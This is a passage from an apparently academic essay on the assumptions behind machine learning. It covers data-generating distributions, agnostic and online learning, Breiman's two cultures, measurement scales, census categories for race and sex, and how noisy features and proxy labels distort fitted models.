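Irreducible error is the smallest expected loss that any function of the chosen features can achieve in the chosen population. Under squared loss, it is the average variance of Y among cases with the same features, which is 0.25 for A alone and 0.09 for A and B. If the loss counts wrong answers instead, the figures are 0.5 and 0.1. The error is irreducible only in the sense that no better function of the same features can lower it, though a better feature may. Adding a feature never raises irreducible error, because a function of A and B need not depend on B. It can raise the error of a fitted model, however, because more features require more cases.

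With enough features to single out every borrower in a finite population, the notion of a true function becomes empty. Each average is then one person's own outcome, so the irreducible error is zero, but the table of averages only lists those outcomes and doesn't help predict the next applicant's.

### The case against data-generating distributions

Lenders want to know about people who have not applied yet. Learning theory covers them by assuming a data-generating distribution. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that no such distribution exists when the cases are people. Höltgen and Williamson published the paper in 2026 at ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Their argument can be set out in five premises:

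1. People construct probabilities and do not discover them, at least in social settings.
2. If the "true distribution" means the frequencies in a whole population, it depends on which population the modeller picks.
3. When the features are detailed, those frequencies are not what anyone wants to learn.
4. Learning theory works without a data-generating distribution.
5. Belief in such distributions does harm.

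They conclude that people who make predictions about people should drop the assumption, even as an idealisation.

Gambling is the hardest case for the first premise, because a fair coin seems to have a real probability of one half. Höltgen and Williamson follow the philosopher Michael Strevens, who attributes this impression to stability. Casinos use roulette, for example, because its odds barely change when a player learns more. Höltgen and Williamson also don't accept quantum mechanics as proof of true probabilities, because it is consistent with a deterministic world. Even in a chancy world, the quantum probability of heads could vary from toss to toss with tiny background differences that nobody can measure. Philosophers still disagree about objective chance, but the argument doesn't depend on settling that question. Social data lack the stability that makes roulette odds useful. Höltgen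 and Williamson cite Nancy Cartwright's observation that physicists looked for quantities that stand in stable relationships, whereas social scientists typically use quantities that interest them directly or are easy to measure.

They have some evidence of their own for the second premise. They predicted the 2018 incomes of people in the four largest US states from census data, using models trained on 2017 alone and models trained on 2014 to 2017. The two versions were about equally accurate, yet around 10 per cent of the individual predictions differed by at least 10 per cent. A defender of true distributions could attribute part of this to estimation error, because flexible models fitted to two samples from the same population also disagree. The disagreement was larger for more finely tuned models, as one would expect if sampling noise contributed.

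The third premise rests on an imagined credit file with a very high income and otherwise favourable details. Only three people among millions match it, and two of them happened to default. The frequency of default is 2/3, but one more case would change it to 1/2 or 3/4, and it would be foolish to refuse the next such applicant because of this figure. Lenders want the general pattern, that higher incomes go with fewer defaults. The natural reply is that the true probability of default for such people is low and these three were an unlucky sample. Statisticians routinely reason this way, but anyone who does so here has to say what the low probability is a fact about, since it is not the frequency among the actual people. That leads back to the first premise.

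The fourth premise is a theorem, which Höltgen and Williamson obtained by adapting one of Vapnik's. Imagine an urn that holds every case of interest, l + k in all. Somebody draws l of them for training, without putting any back, and k remain. Vapnik calculated the probability of a misleading sample, whereas Höltgen and Williamson count the misleading draws. Let h be the capacity of the hypothesis class and t a tolerance. A draw is misleading if, for some function in the class, the error rate on the remaining cases differs from the training error by more than t. Provided that k ≥ l > 2/t, the share of misleading draws is less than

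9 × (2l)^h / h! × e^(−t²l/4)

For straight-line boundaries between two classes on two features, h is 3. With 20,000 training cases and a tolerance of ten percentage points, fewer than 2 draws in 100 million are misleading. (With 10,000 cases the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing.)

The theorem doesn't require a distribution, but it also doesn't show that the actual training set is one of the good draws. When a bank trains on past customers to predict future ones, that division may be one of the rare misleading ones. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that treating all draws as equally probable would be an additional assumption, and that a modeller still needs some reason to believe that new cases are similar to old ones. The advantage of their framework is that this similarity is between two actual groups of people, so someone can eventually check it.

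### What the assumption costs

The harms in the fifth premise mostly come from mistaking a low average error for closeness to the truth. The Austrian public employment service developed a model to help allocate job training. When critics attacked it, the service replied that the model's predictions follow "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If each jobseeker had a true probability of finding work, a low error would be enough to justify the model. Höltgen and Williamson argue that without such probabilities, the service has to justify its choice of features, time frame and loss function. They add that nobody can observe the error in an individual's predicted probability, unlike the error in a predicted height.

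They also think the assumption makes it easy to dismiss disagreement between models. In work they cite on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis, models with near-optimal loss commonly gave the same person probabilities that differed by 20 to 40 percentage points. People who believe in a true probability will regard this as an approximation problem that more data would fix, while those who don't will ask why a person's loan should depend on which model the bank happened to choose.

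Fairness research is another example. Theorists measure the accuracy lost to fairness requirements against the best possible classifier, so every requirement seems to reduce accuracy. But trained models are rarely close to that optimum. In experiments by Höltgen and Nuria Oliver, leaving out a protected attribute reduced disparate impact, a measure of how unequally a model's decisions fall on different groups, by 15 to 80 per cent with hardly any loss of accuracy. Similarly, people who believe that each student has a true individual risk of dropping out may think it more promising to identify at-risk students than to address differences between school districts.

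Theorists usually start from a given set of features and so overlook how those features were chosen. A person's risk of lung cancer depends on which features are taken into account, such as age, country, smoking or diet, and with enough detail the group of people with the same features shrinks to that one person. Höltgen and Williamson argue that someone constructed this profile and then substituted it for the person.

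These examples show that people make these mistakes, but it is harder to show that the assumption causes them. The Austrian agency had a model to defend, and it might have called the results objective regardless of what its staff had learned about probability. A statistician can also believe in data-generating distributions and still document every choice.

Höltgen and Williamson would have modellers name the populations on which they train, validate and use a model, instead of assuming a data-generating distribution, and explain why they expect those populations to be similar in the respects that matter. The aim would be a good model for a stated purpose. Its loss need not be an average, and could give more weight to the people the model serves worst. Höltgen and Williamson would keep data-generating distributions for stable settings such as gambling, and they accept that many languages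 may be stable enough too.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, take a position in between, keeping true probabilities as the thing to learn but leaving open whether any exist. They reject the usual proof that a machine can learn them, because it assumes independent draws from one distribution. No finite record can establish that assumption, and the assumption already contains the structure that the machine is supposed to discover. They instead require a machine to derive from its record that its estimates will converge. They prove this is possible in one example, the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealised collection of text. This fits Höltgen and Williamson's view better than it may seem to, since a finite collection is a population. Kim and Kang also hold that approximation is possible only where exact learning is. That standard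 is much higher than a lender who only wants fewer bad loans would accept.

### Denying the target as well

Höltgen and Williamson accept that a borrower defaulted but doubt that the borrower had a true probability of default. Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, goes further and questions the correct answers themselves.

Yang observes that the main branches of supervised learning assume a true target for each case, even when they treat the available labels as inaccurate. Researchers who work with noisy labels or several annotators increasingly suspect that some tasks have no clear answer. Yang considers this suspicion too weak, because saying that a true target may not exist doesn't reject it. Yang therefore posits that no true target exists objectively as "a universally accessible object". If so, experts have no privileged claim to the right label, and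 experts, modellers and laypeople can all contribute. Yang calls this democratic supervision. In practice, each case receives at least two "inaccurate true targets", each capturing some of the relevant facts, and a model is judged by its logical consistency with the facts in the whole set. Yang tried the approach on marking bicycle lanes in street images, deliberately treating the research team as non-experts for whom no true target existed.

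The word "accessible" makes this position weaker than it sounds, because most people who believe in a true answer would agree that not everyone can access it. Yang also recommends adopting the assumption even where a true target physically exists, as it presumably does for a painted bicycle lane. The assumption is therefore a working method, and one can judge it by its results without settling whether a true target exists.

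The definition requires each inaccurate target to contain a subset of the facts that characterise an underlying target, which Yang keeps as a "latent" reference that the algorithms never use. This is a problem because mistaken labels, unlike partial ones, don't meet the requirement. If a contributor marks a parking bay as a bicycle lane, somebody has to be able to call that an error, and the natural way to do so is to point to where the lane is. The case for doing without a true target is much stronger for questions such as whether a comment is offensive, where informed people may disagree without anyone being mistaken.

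### Learning without a true function

Theorists of machine learning can reply that they gave up the true function long ago. An early model of learning, known as PAC (for "probably approximately correct"), did assume that some function in the hypothesis class produced every label. Agnostic learning drops this. In the words of *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), "one cannot assume that the labels correspond to a fixed function at all." The definition in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) is short. Let opt be the lowest error rate that any function in the class achieves. An algorithm learns agnostically up to a tolerance t if, with high probability, it produces a rule with an error rate of at most

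opt + t

Agnostic learning promises only to do nearly as well as the best function in the class, which may not be good. In the borrowers example, if the class contains only functions of A, opt is 0.5, and an algorithm that does no better than a coin toss counts as having learned successfully. The definition also gives no reason to record B. Agnostic learning still assumes that the cases are independent draws from a single distribution, so it answers the objection that there is no true function but not Höltgen and Williamson's objection to the distribution.

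The relative standard has a large practical benefit. Wasserman applies it to the lasso, a method that fits a linear rule while capping the total size of its weights. The true average of Y given X may be any function, and with many features there is no hope of estimating it. But the lasso's expected squared error comes close to that of the best linear rule under the same cap, and the guaranteed limit on the gap grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. For a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability, going from 100 features to 10,000 raises that limit by about 31 per cent. Stone's curse of dimensionality does not apply, because the lasso is compared with other linear rules and not with f.

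Wasserman calls this result assumption-free because it holds for any distribution of bounded variables, though it still assumes that the variables have a distribution. In *Distribution Free M-estimation*, Areces and Duchi identify which problems in a broad class of optimisation problems can be solved without restricting the distribution and which cannot.

Online prediction does away with the distribution too. Wasserman describes a game in which each outcome is 0 or 1 and the sequence may be anything at all, even one that an opponent designs. Before each round, N experts, who may be people or computer programs, give forecasts between 0 and 1. The forecaster predicts a weighted average of these, then sees the outcome and incurs a loss equal to its distance from the prediction. An expert whose losses so far add up to S gets a weight proportional to e^(−γS), so that influence passes to those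 who have done well. With γ = √(8 ln N / n), the forecaster's average loss over n rounds exceeds that of the best expert by at most

√(ln N / 2n)

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, γ is about 0.14. An expert whose total loss is 10 higher than the leader's has about a quarter of the leader's weight. Whatever the outcomes are, the forecaster's average loss per round ends up within 0.034 of the best expert's.

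The guarantee does not ensure that the forecaster is accurate. Suppose that one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the outcomes alternate. Both experts have an average loss of 0.5, so a forecaster who matches them meets the guarantee while missing an obvious pattern. The comparison is also retrospective and gives no error rate for the next case. The forecaster must also learn every outcome promptly, but a lender may wait years to see whether a loan is repaid and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Höltgen and Williamson accept that related online methods need hardly any assumptions, but reply that without some assumption about the future, nobody can say how good predictions will be in absolute terms.

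### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman, a statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, gave the best-known defence of treating f as only a device for prediction. He pictured nature as a black box that takes in X and puts out Y, and described two cultures among the people who study it. Data modellers assume a particular mechanism inside the box, such as a linear formula with random noise, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts Y well. Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he thought this harmed the profession.

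Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism rather than nature's, and that the usual checks rarely reveal the difference. In a simulated problem with seven features, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Many different models can also pass the same checks. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of thirty, and many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which features matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same event. Training a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

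Breiman reasoned that if the data cannot identify a single mechanism, one should judge a model by its accuracy on cases held back from training. By that standard, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, usually beat a single readable tree. It cut the error rate from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent in recognising printed letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent in predicting diabetes.

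Two of Breiman's own projects show what this attitude does and doesn't require. In one, his team predicted from mass spectra whether a chemical compound contains chlorine. They studied the traces that chlorine leaves in a spectrum and turned them into 1,500 yes/no questions for a decision tree, which was right 95 per cent of the time. The questions relied on chemistry, but the tree needed no model of how a molecule breaks apart. The other project, which aimed to predict Los Angeles ozone levels twelve hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables, failed because it produced too many false alarms.

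Breiman's black box still contains a mechanism, which may be partly unknowable, and his theory still assumes independent draws from one unknown distribution. In a published comment, David Cox conceded that a black box may be the better choice when new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. A good record under present conditions is weak support for such predictions, and a forecaster needs some understanding of the process, which means an f closer to a law.

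Breiman argued that algorithmic modellers did not have to give up understanding, and that they could extract more reliable information about the relationship between X and Y than data modellers did. But the Rashomon effect applies to black boxes too. Each of the 32 network solutions gave a different picture of the data, and accuracy gave no basis for choosing between them.

### Hundreds of lines instead of one

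Bayesian statistics appears to offer another way to avoid assuming one true function, by keeping many functions and believing each to some degree. Schindler and colleagues try this on the ten words they had earlier fitted with a straight line. Their starting distribution, or prior, for the intercept was the positive half of a bell curve that peaks at zero. A sampling program then drew 16,000 pairs of slope and intercept in proportion to their plausibility given the data. The graph shows 500 of the resulting lines as a spreading bundle. They say that the hundreds of alternatives undermine the authority of the single line, and suggest that Bayesian analysis may implicitly assume infinitely many possible functions, believed to different degrees, rather than a universal one. They hope this leaves room for "pluriversal" knowledge, a term from decolonial theory for several ways of knowing that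 nobody has to translate into one.

They themselves raise the serious objection that all the lines share one coordinate grid, so whoever draws the graph has already decided that word counts and article counts are what matter. A reader who thinks the meaning of "probability" differs from article to article cannot express this by choosing another line. They write that some things do not readily map to numbers, and that a graph has to be considered alongside other ways of describing the world.

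The lines also share one prior, and an analyst with a different prior would get a different bundle. The least-squares intercept was 4.206, which this prior makes about 7,000 times less plausible than an intercept near zero. That helps explain why the average intercept came down to 1.065. The bundle therefore gives little weight to the least-squares line, although it was meant only to present that line as less definitive.

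A Bayesian can read the bundle of lines as uncertainty about a single true line. Schindler and colleagues introduce a prior as a way to express knowledge about the values that a parameter can take, and many Bayesians would say that the slope has one true value, which they don't know. The spread then measures their ignorance. Others treat the slope as just a tool for making predictions and don't believe there is a true line. Both groups do the same calculation, so it isn't evidence for either view. Höltgen and Williamson point out that researchers often justify even models built on subjective Bayesian statistics with results that assume a data-generating distribution.

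The effect of more data is also evidence against the pluralist reading. The width of such a bundle of lines typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so using a thousand words instead of ten would make it about a tenth as wide. With enough words, the lines would merge into one, even if the relationship were not a straight line.

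## What is assumed about features: measurement and categories

The function f needs an input X, whether people take f to be a law, an average or a device. Before anyone chooses a hypothesis class or a loss for data about people, somebody has to decide what counts as a case, which properties to record and how to write them down.

### From a newborn to a row of numbers

Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, quotes the evaluation researcher Michael Quinn Patton on the birth of a granddaughter. The hospital recorded her weight and height, the length of the labour, the time of birth and her Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition. It also recorded her name, but not why her parents chose it or what her birth meant to the family.

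Suppose the hospital wants to predict from such records which babies will need to come back within a month. It first has to decide whether each row stands for a baby, a mother or a birth. Twins are two babies but one birth, and if each baby gets a row, their mother's details appear twice. Census-takers have the same problem with people who move about. In *Ethnic group, England and Wales* (2022), the Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts "usual residents", meaning people who had a permanent UK address or who had stayed, or intended to stay, in the UK for at least twelve months. Someone who came for an eleven-month contract and had no permanent UK address does not appear in those tables.

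The properties usually come from what staff already record. Whether anyone at home can help with feeding may matter for readmission, but the midwife's form has no box for it. The hospital also has to choose how to record each property. It can record birth weight in grams or only whether it was below 2,500 grams, the usual cut-off for low weight. The cut-off separates babies of 2,490 and 2,510 grams but groups babies of 2,510 and 4,000 grams together. For the mother's marital status, the hospital needs a list of categories, and staff have to record any status missing from the list under another category.

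Every value is also recorded at a particular time. Midwives usually give an Apgar score one minute after birth and another at five minutes, so a column headed "Apgar" could hold either score. A value entered after the baby returned to hospital would make the model look excellent in testing, but it would be unavailable when a doctor needs the prediction.

Some boxes will be blank. A midwife may have forgotten to record the score, or been busy rushing the baby to intensive care. If the hospital drops incomplete rows, the training data leaves out those emergencies. If it fills the gaps with the average, some of the sickest babies get ordinary scores. It can instead add a yes/no column for "score missing", which lets the model learn that missing scores are linked to worse outcomes. That column stops helping if the hospital switches to software that requires every box to be filled in.

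### What the numbers mean

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement by what one can do to the numbers without losing information:

- On a nominal scale, such as marital status or blood group, numbers are only labels, and any relabelling that keeps the categories apart is as good as any other.
- On an ordinal scale, such as "poor, fair, good", the order matters but the gaps mean nothing, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 10 are equally correct.
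- On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal gaps mean equal differences, but zero is arbitrary.

Stevens added a ratio scale for quantities with a true zero, such as weight, where it makes sense to call one value twice another.

Averaging ordinal data is a common source of error, because the result depends on the numbers chosen for the categories. Suppose two patients rate one ward "fair" and "fair", and two others rate a second ward "poor" and "good". If poor, fair and good are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both wards average 2. If they are coded as 1, 2 and 10, the second ward averages 5.5 and looks far better, although the ratings are the same. The Apgar score also adds up ordinal ratings, giving 0, 1 or 2 each for muscle tone, pulse, reflex response, appearance and breathing. A baby who is blue all over but otherwise fine scores 8, as does one with slightly weak breathing and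 muscle tone. Doctors still find the total useful. How much harm the coding does also depends on the method, since a decision tree that splits one ordinal feature at a threshold uses only its order.

Nominal data cause more problems because they are often stored as numbers. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) defines coding as assigning a numeric code to each answer about race and ethnicity. A program that reads a column of these codes cannot distinguish them from quantities.

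A straight line fitted to category codes can give different predictions when the categories are renumbered, even though the numbering is arbitrary. Suppose a ward wants to predict how many visitors a new mother will have from her marital status, coded 1 for single, 2 for married and 3 for divorced. The line's prediction for married mothers has to be exactly halfway between its predictions for single and divorced mothers. If the true averages are 4, 10 and 4, with equal numbers of mothers in each category, the best line is flat and predicts 6 for everybody. If the codes for married and divorced are swapped, the averages in code order become 4, 4 and 10, and the best line predicts 3 for single mothers, 6 for divorced mothers and 9 for married mothers.

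One-hot coding avoids this by giving each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 in the others. A married mother becomes (0, 1, 0). A linear model can then give each category a separate weight and predict 4, 10 and 4. This coding removes the implied order and puts every pair of categories equally far apart. Equal distance is also an assumption. Methods that compare cases by distance will treat "divorced" as being as far from "separated" as from "single".

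Changing the code doesn't change the list of categories. There is still no column for widows, and a woman who has lived with her partner for ten years has to be coded as (1, 0, 0), the same as a woman who lives alone. Even a flexible model can't recover a difference that people had no way to record on the form.

### Abbott's objection

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in 1988 that regression requires a world of fixed entities with attributes, and that most of the great traditions in sociology deny the social world is like that. Malik applies the argument to machine learning, which uses the same tables of entities and attributes.

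Describing people as rows of features loses the order of events. Two mothers may both have "divorced" and "unemployed" in their rows, but one lost her job and then her marriage, while the other gave up work after the divorce to look after a child. Abbott wrote that historical explanation in the traditions of Marx and Weber consists of such stories. The rows also lose context. Symbolic interactionists, who study how people create meaning in their dealings with one another, hold that what an event means depends on where it falls in an encounter or a life. Finally, the rows lose what an attribute meant for each person. "Divorced" may stand for the loss of half the household's income or for escape from a violent husband, and Abbott pointed out that Marxian and Weberian sociologists deny that an attribute has only one set of causal consequences.

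Malik distinguishes two assumptions a modeller might make. The stronger is that the world really consists of entities with properties, and the weaker is only that one can usefully know it in those terms. Anyone who treats f as a device needs just the weaker assumption, and often needs to assume only that the table keeps enough information for the prediction. Patton, too, accepted that hospital measurements are the right tool for spotting trends across many births.

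Parts of the objection have technical answers. Abbott was writing about linear regression, where each attribute has one weight for everybody. In a decision tree or a neural network, the effect of "divorced" can depend on every other column. A modeller can also add dates or use a method that uses the order of events. Malik replies that a time series lets an entity change, but the entity still has one fixed value under one interpretation at any given moment. A method by Karthik Dinakar lets different annotators sort the same observation into different groups, although the observation stays fixed.

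So a better model can restore sequence and some context if someone recorded them. It can't restore much of the meaning, because each cell holds one answer and the person who filled it in may have had several. It is easier to judge how much this matters by looking at a column that thousands of datasets contain.

### Race and ethnicity in four censuses

Census forms in the United States and the United Kingdom offer different answer options. The table compares the American categories defined in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Topic of Race* with the British options listed by the Government Statistical Service (2026). People choose their own answers, so each entry shows only the most likely choice.

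| Background | United States, 2020 | England, 2021 | Scotland, 2022 | Northern Ireland, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arab | White | Arab, under "Other ethnic group" | Arab, under "Other ethnic group" | Write-in under "Any other" |
| Polish | White | Write-in under "White" | Polish, under "White" | White |
| Filipino | Asian | Write-in under "Asian" | Write-in under "Asian" | Filipino |
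| One White and one Black Caribbean parent | White and Black, both ticked | White and Black Caribbean | Write-in under "Mixed" | Write-in under "Mixed" |

The American form also had a separate question on Hispanic origin, and people of Hispanic origin could choose any race. The British forms had no such question, and in England and Wales 76,000 people wrote in "Hispanic or Latin American" under "Any other ethnic group".

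A model trained on American records with a column for "White" has therefore learned an average over a group that includes Egyptians. If the model were used in England, the column would have the same name but cover a different group of people, even with every form filled in correctly in both countries.

Even within one country, the values recorded for a feature depend on the design of the form. The ONS reports that the "Any other ethnic group" category grew from 333,000 people in 2011 to 924,000 in 2021, and attributes part of the rise to a new online search box that made it easier to write in an answer. In the 2021 census, 77,000 people wrote "Sikh" under that heading and another 23,000 under "Asian", while 524,000 gave Sikh as their religion. A feature for being Sikh would therefore include far more people if it were taken from the religion question than from the ethnic group question.

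A person's answer may vary too. In the Government Analysis Function's *Review of the ethnicity harmonised standard*, British government statisticians, who design the response categories, accept that people may describe their ethnicity differently for different purposes, to different people and at different times in their lives. This is close to what the symbolic interactionists claimed.

Both countries are now revising their lists. The British statisticians asked which groups needed their own tick-box and received requests for over 180. By October 2026 they had narrowed these to Jewish, Kurdish, Latin American, Sikh, Somali and Ukrainian, plus separate boxes for Gypsies and Irish Travellers, but they did not promise that any would appear in the standard due in spring 2027. They have to weigh the requests against space on the paper form and comparability with earlier data. The Royal Statistical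 Society (RSS) told them that adding options is not enough and asked for a review from first principles.

In the United States, new federal standards in 2024 merged the race and Hispanic questions and added a box for "Middle Eastern or North African", so agencies no longer have to count people in that group as White. The government has since pushed the deadline for adopting the standards back to September 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Some agencies have already changed their surveys, but the Census Bureau has halted the change to its largest survey. Until all agencies switch, the same Egyptian American can be counted as White in one federal dataset but not in another from the same year.

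The race column may also disappear from census data. In September 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) proposed restricting demographic questions in the census, calling race an example of "immaterial personal characteristics". The yearly American Community Survey could still ask such questions. But a critic told Axios, in *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), that the census provides the benchmark and the survey isn't meant to count the population.

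A modeller can still predict well within one country with one form, but these problems undermine a common test for discrimination, in which an auditor changes the entry for race, leaves the rest of the row alone and checks whether the prediction changes. Malik reports the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the altered row describes a person who could not exist, because race has already shaped the schooling, address and income in the other columns. The test does show whether the model uses the race column directly, but a model that ignores that column passes even if it reaches the same result from the address.

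### Sex and gender

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend that argument to sex, which many modellers regard as the simplest column. Most forms offer two options for it, and programs that classify gender from photographs usually have the same two outputs, even when the face is ambiguous or the person is uncertain. One-hot coding these options replaces one column with two, but neither represents a non-binary person.

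Related properties can enter the data indirectly. The 2020 American census had no question on sexual orientation, but people living with a partner could describe the partner as "opposite-sex" or "same-sex". An analyst can build a feature from these answers for couples who live together, but it will be blank for everybody else, and filling the blanks with "heterosexual" would mean making up data.

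Adding a question does not always help. In 2021, the census in England and Wales included a voluntary question on whether people's gender was the same as their sex registered at birth. About 262,000 people, or 0.5 per cent of those aged 16 and over, answered no. The share was surprisingly high among people who did not speak English well, and the statistics office later accepted that some of them may have misread the question. In 2024 the figures lost their status as accredited official statistics. The group is so small that rare mistakes can greatly distort its measured size. If 3 people in 1,000 answered no by accident, they would account for more than half of the no answers.

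### Three things that can be wrong with a feature

A measure can be noisy, meaning it is right on average but off by a random amount each time. Repeating the measurement and averaging the results reduces the noise.

A measurement can also capture the wrong thing, and repeating it then makes the wrong answer more precise. Starr and Pao describe a case in *The Multiracial Complication* (2024). In 2020 the Census Bureau began asking people who ticked "White" or "Black" to list their origins as well, and an algorithm added a second race if an origin did not match the box they had ticked. It recorded a person who ticked only "White" and wrote "Argentina" as "White" and "some other race", and a White person who wrote "South African" as Black and White. The census put the multiracial share of the population at 10.2 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent in the bureau's own survey the year before.

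The multiracial count rose most among people over 65, by almost 700 per cent in ten years. If more mixed births or changing identities had caused the jump, it should have been largest among the young. The bureau has not published what the count would have been under the old rules, so Starr and Pao compared its surveys from before and after the change. The number of Hispanic people classed as White alone fell by about two thirds in two years, while the number classed as "White and some other race" grew roughly eightfold. Starr and Pao conclude that the bureau had confused where people's ancestors came from with how people identify.

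Finally, a measure can be accurate in the place it was designed for but not elsewhere. For example, neither averaging nor a better question on the American form would make the American category "White" match the English one. This problem can be fixed by storing detailed answers and regrouping them for each use. The ONS can do this to some extent because it sorted its write-in answers into 287 groups. But if a file records only "White", Egyptians can't be separated from the rest of that category.

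A feature may be useful for pure prediction even if it measures the wrong thing. Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, remarks that sociologists have no "classometer" and have to infer social class from signs such as salary, food and films, none of which can fully stand in for it. A shop can use its customers' salaries to predict what they will buy, whether or not salary measures class. Problems arise if someone interprets the weight on salary as the effect of class, or if salary becomes a weaker predictor of spending.

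### What noise does to a slope

Noise is the only one of these faults with a simple formula. Suppose Y = a + bX + ε, but the file contains a noisy version of X,

W = X + U

where the error U averages zero and has nothing to do with X or ε. With plenty of data, the least-squares slope of Y on W is their covariance divided by the variance of W. The error adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at b × var(X), but it does add to the variance. The fitted slope is therefore

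b × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U))

Statisticians call the fraction var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)) the reliability of the measure. If var(X) is 6 and var(U) is 4, the reliability is 0.6, and the fitted slope is 60 per cent of the true slope. People with a high W tend to have a positive error, so their X is on average closer to the mean than their W is.

Someone who uses the slope to work out what would happen to Y if X rose by one gets an answer that is 40 per cent too small. For predicting Y from W, however, the shrunken slope is exactly right. Suppose the true slope b is 1. When W is 10 above average, the best linear guess is that X and Y are both 6 above average. Leaving aside ε, the average squared error is 2.4 with a slope of 0.6 and 4 with a slope of 1. The noise still reduces accuracy, since a clean X would leave no error beyond ε, but no other straight line in W predicts Y better.

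This reassurance holds only while the noise stays the same. Suppose a lender has two groups of equal size with the same average and spread of true creditworthiness. One group has long credit histories, and the other has short ones, which measure creditworthiness less well.

| | Long histories | Short histories |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true value | 6 | 6 |
| Variance of the error | 4 | 14 |
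| Reliability | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Best prediction when W is 10 above average | +6 | +3 |
| Prediction from one line fitted to everybody | +4 | +4 |

The single line has a slope of 0.4, which is wrong for both groups. It underrates the best applicants with long histories and overrates the best-looking ones with short histories. (Below the average, the errors go the other way.)

The lender could fit a separate line to each group, which would give the best predictions the records allow. Suppose it then lends only to people whose predicted value is at least 3 above average. If the values follow bell curves, 11 per cent of each group have true values that high, but only about 6 per cent of the first group and about 1 per cent of the second have predictions that high. The second group's share is smaller because its noisier records keep the predictions closer to the average. A better algorithm would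 not help, since the predictions are already the best possible from these records, but better records for the second group would.

Moving a model between places has a similar effect, even when the new place has better data. A slope of 0.6 that a lender fitted to noisy files will be too flat for a town with perfect files, where a W that is 10 above average means the true value is also 10 above average. When a model has several features, some of the weight that a noisy feature loses moves to others that correlate with it. If incomes are badly recorded, the model may rely on postcodes instead.

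### Features that a model finds for itself

Supporters of deep learning can answer that much of this concerns an older way of working, in which people chose the features, as Breiman's team did for its mass spectra. A deep network can take the raw spectrum as input, and its layers learn to compute intermediate quantities that help reduce the loss. The list of numbers a layer computes for a case is a learned representation. In a language model, a word's representation also depends on the words around it, so "discharged" has different representations in a hospital note and an army record.

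In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published a model that partly meets Abbott's objection. It treats the lives of people in Danish registers as sequences of events, such as diagnoses and changes of job, and so keeps the order that an ordinary table loses. Pardo-Guerra argues that prediction in social science has not generally improved and mentions this model as a possible exception, though one that seems "slightly atheoretical". Its diagnoses and occupations still come from official lists of codes. TabPFN, the 2025 foundation model for tables, saves its users much modelling work but also starts from columns that somebody has already defined.

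Pardo-Guerra doubts that any such system can escape fixed categories, because its training data contain classifications from only part of the world and capturing all the ways people classify one another is impractical. That seems too strong for features. A network can take a person's own words as input, including "Somali", without a predefined category for it. It can also take the country as an input, so that "White" affects the output differently in each country. The objection is stronger when the targets are themselves categories.

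Pardo-Guerra's point about scale is more persuasive. Data get their meaning from the circumstances in which people produced them, and having a billion social media posts instead of a thousand doesn't make those circumstances any clearer. Malik cites a related 2017 argument by Yarden Katz, who used famous photographs, some of them of racial segregation in America, to show that image recognition misses their context. The example is dated, because models trained on both text and images can now explain many famous photographs. But they can do so because people have written about those photographs at length, and much of the context of a snapshot that nobody has described may be missing from the pixels.

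Learned features also depend on who is in the data. Radford and Joseph (2020), in *Theory In, Theory Out*, describe a popular language-detection tool that often failed to recognise African-American English as English. Researchers who used it to filter foreign-language posts out of their collections also removed many posts by Black Americans, and a network trained on the filtered collections can't learn from those posts. The data also depend on what people were able to publish. Pardo-Guerra cites 2026 research by Hannah Waight and colleagues on how state control of the media influences large language models.

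A network can correct some faults in a data format, but it can't recover information that the format had no room for. In Google's scans of books spanning more than a century, software misread the old long s as an f. The error is so regular that a model can learn from context that "beft" means "best". On Northern Ireland's 2021 census form, a Polish immigrant and a neighbour whose family has always lived in Belfast would both tick "White", with no line to add anything, so no representation learned from that column can tell them apart.

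## What is assumed about targets: constructs, proxies and labels

A deep network can learn features from raw data, but somebody has to supply its targets. Often no record contains what a modeller wants to predict. A hospital may want to know how much care each patient will need next year, but its records contain only bills, diagnoses and test results.

### Constructs, proxies and ground truth

Social scientists use the word construct for something they want to know but can't observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending as examples. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for a construct, as income often does for socioeconomic status. Anyone who uses a proxy assumes some relationship between the two, which may not hold in every case. An artist with a fortune and a tiny income,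 for instance, has a higher socioeconomic status than their income suggests.

Ground truth is the set of labels that a team treats as correct answers in training and testing. Jacobs and Wallach object that people often treat measurements of constructs as ground truth and then forget the assumptions behind those measurements.

What a bad label does to a fitted function is easy to write down. Let T be the construct, Y the label, and U = Y − T the labelling error. With squared loss, the best function of the features is the average label,

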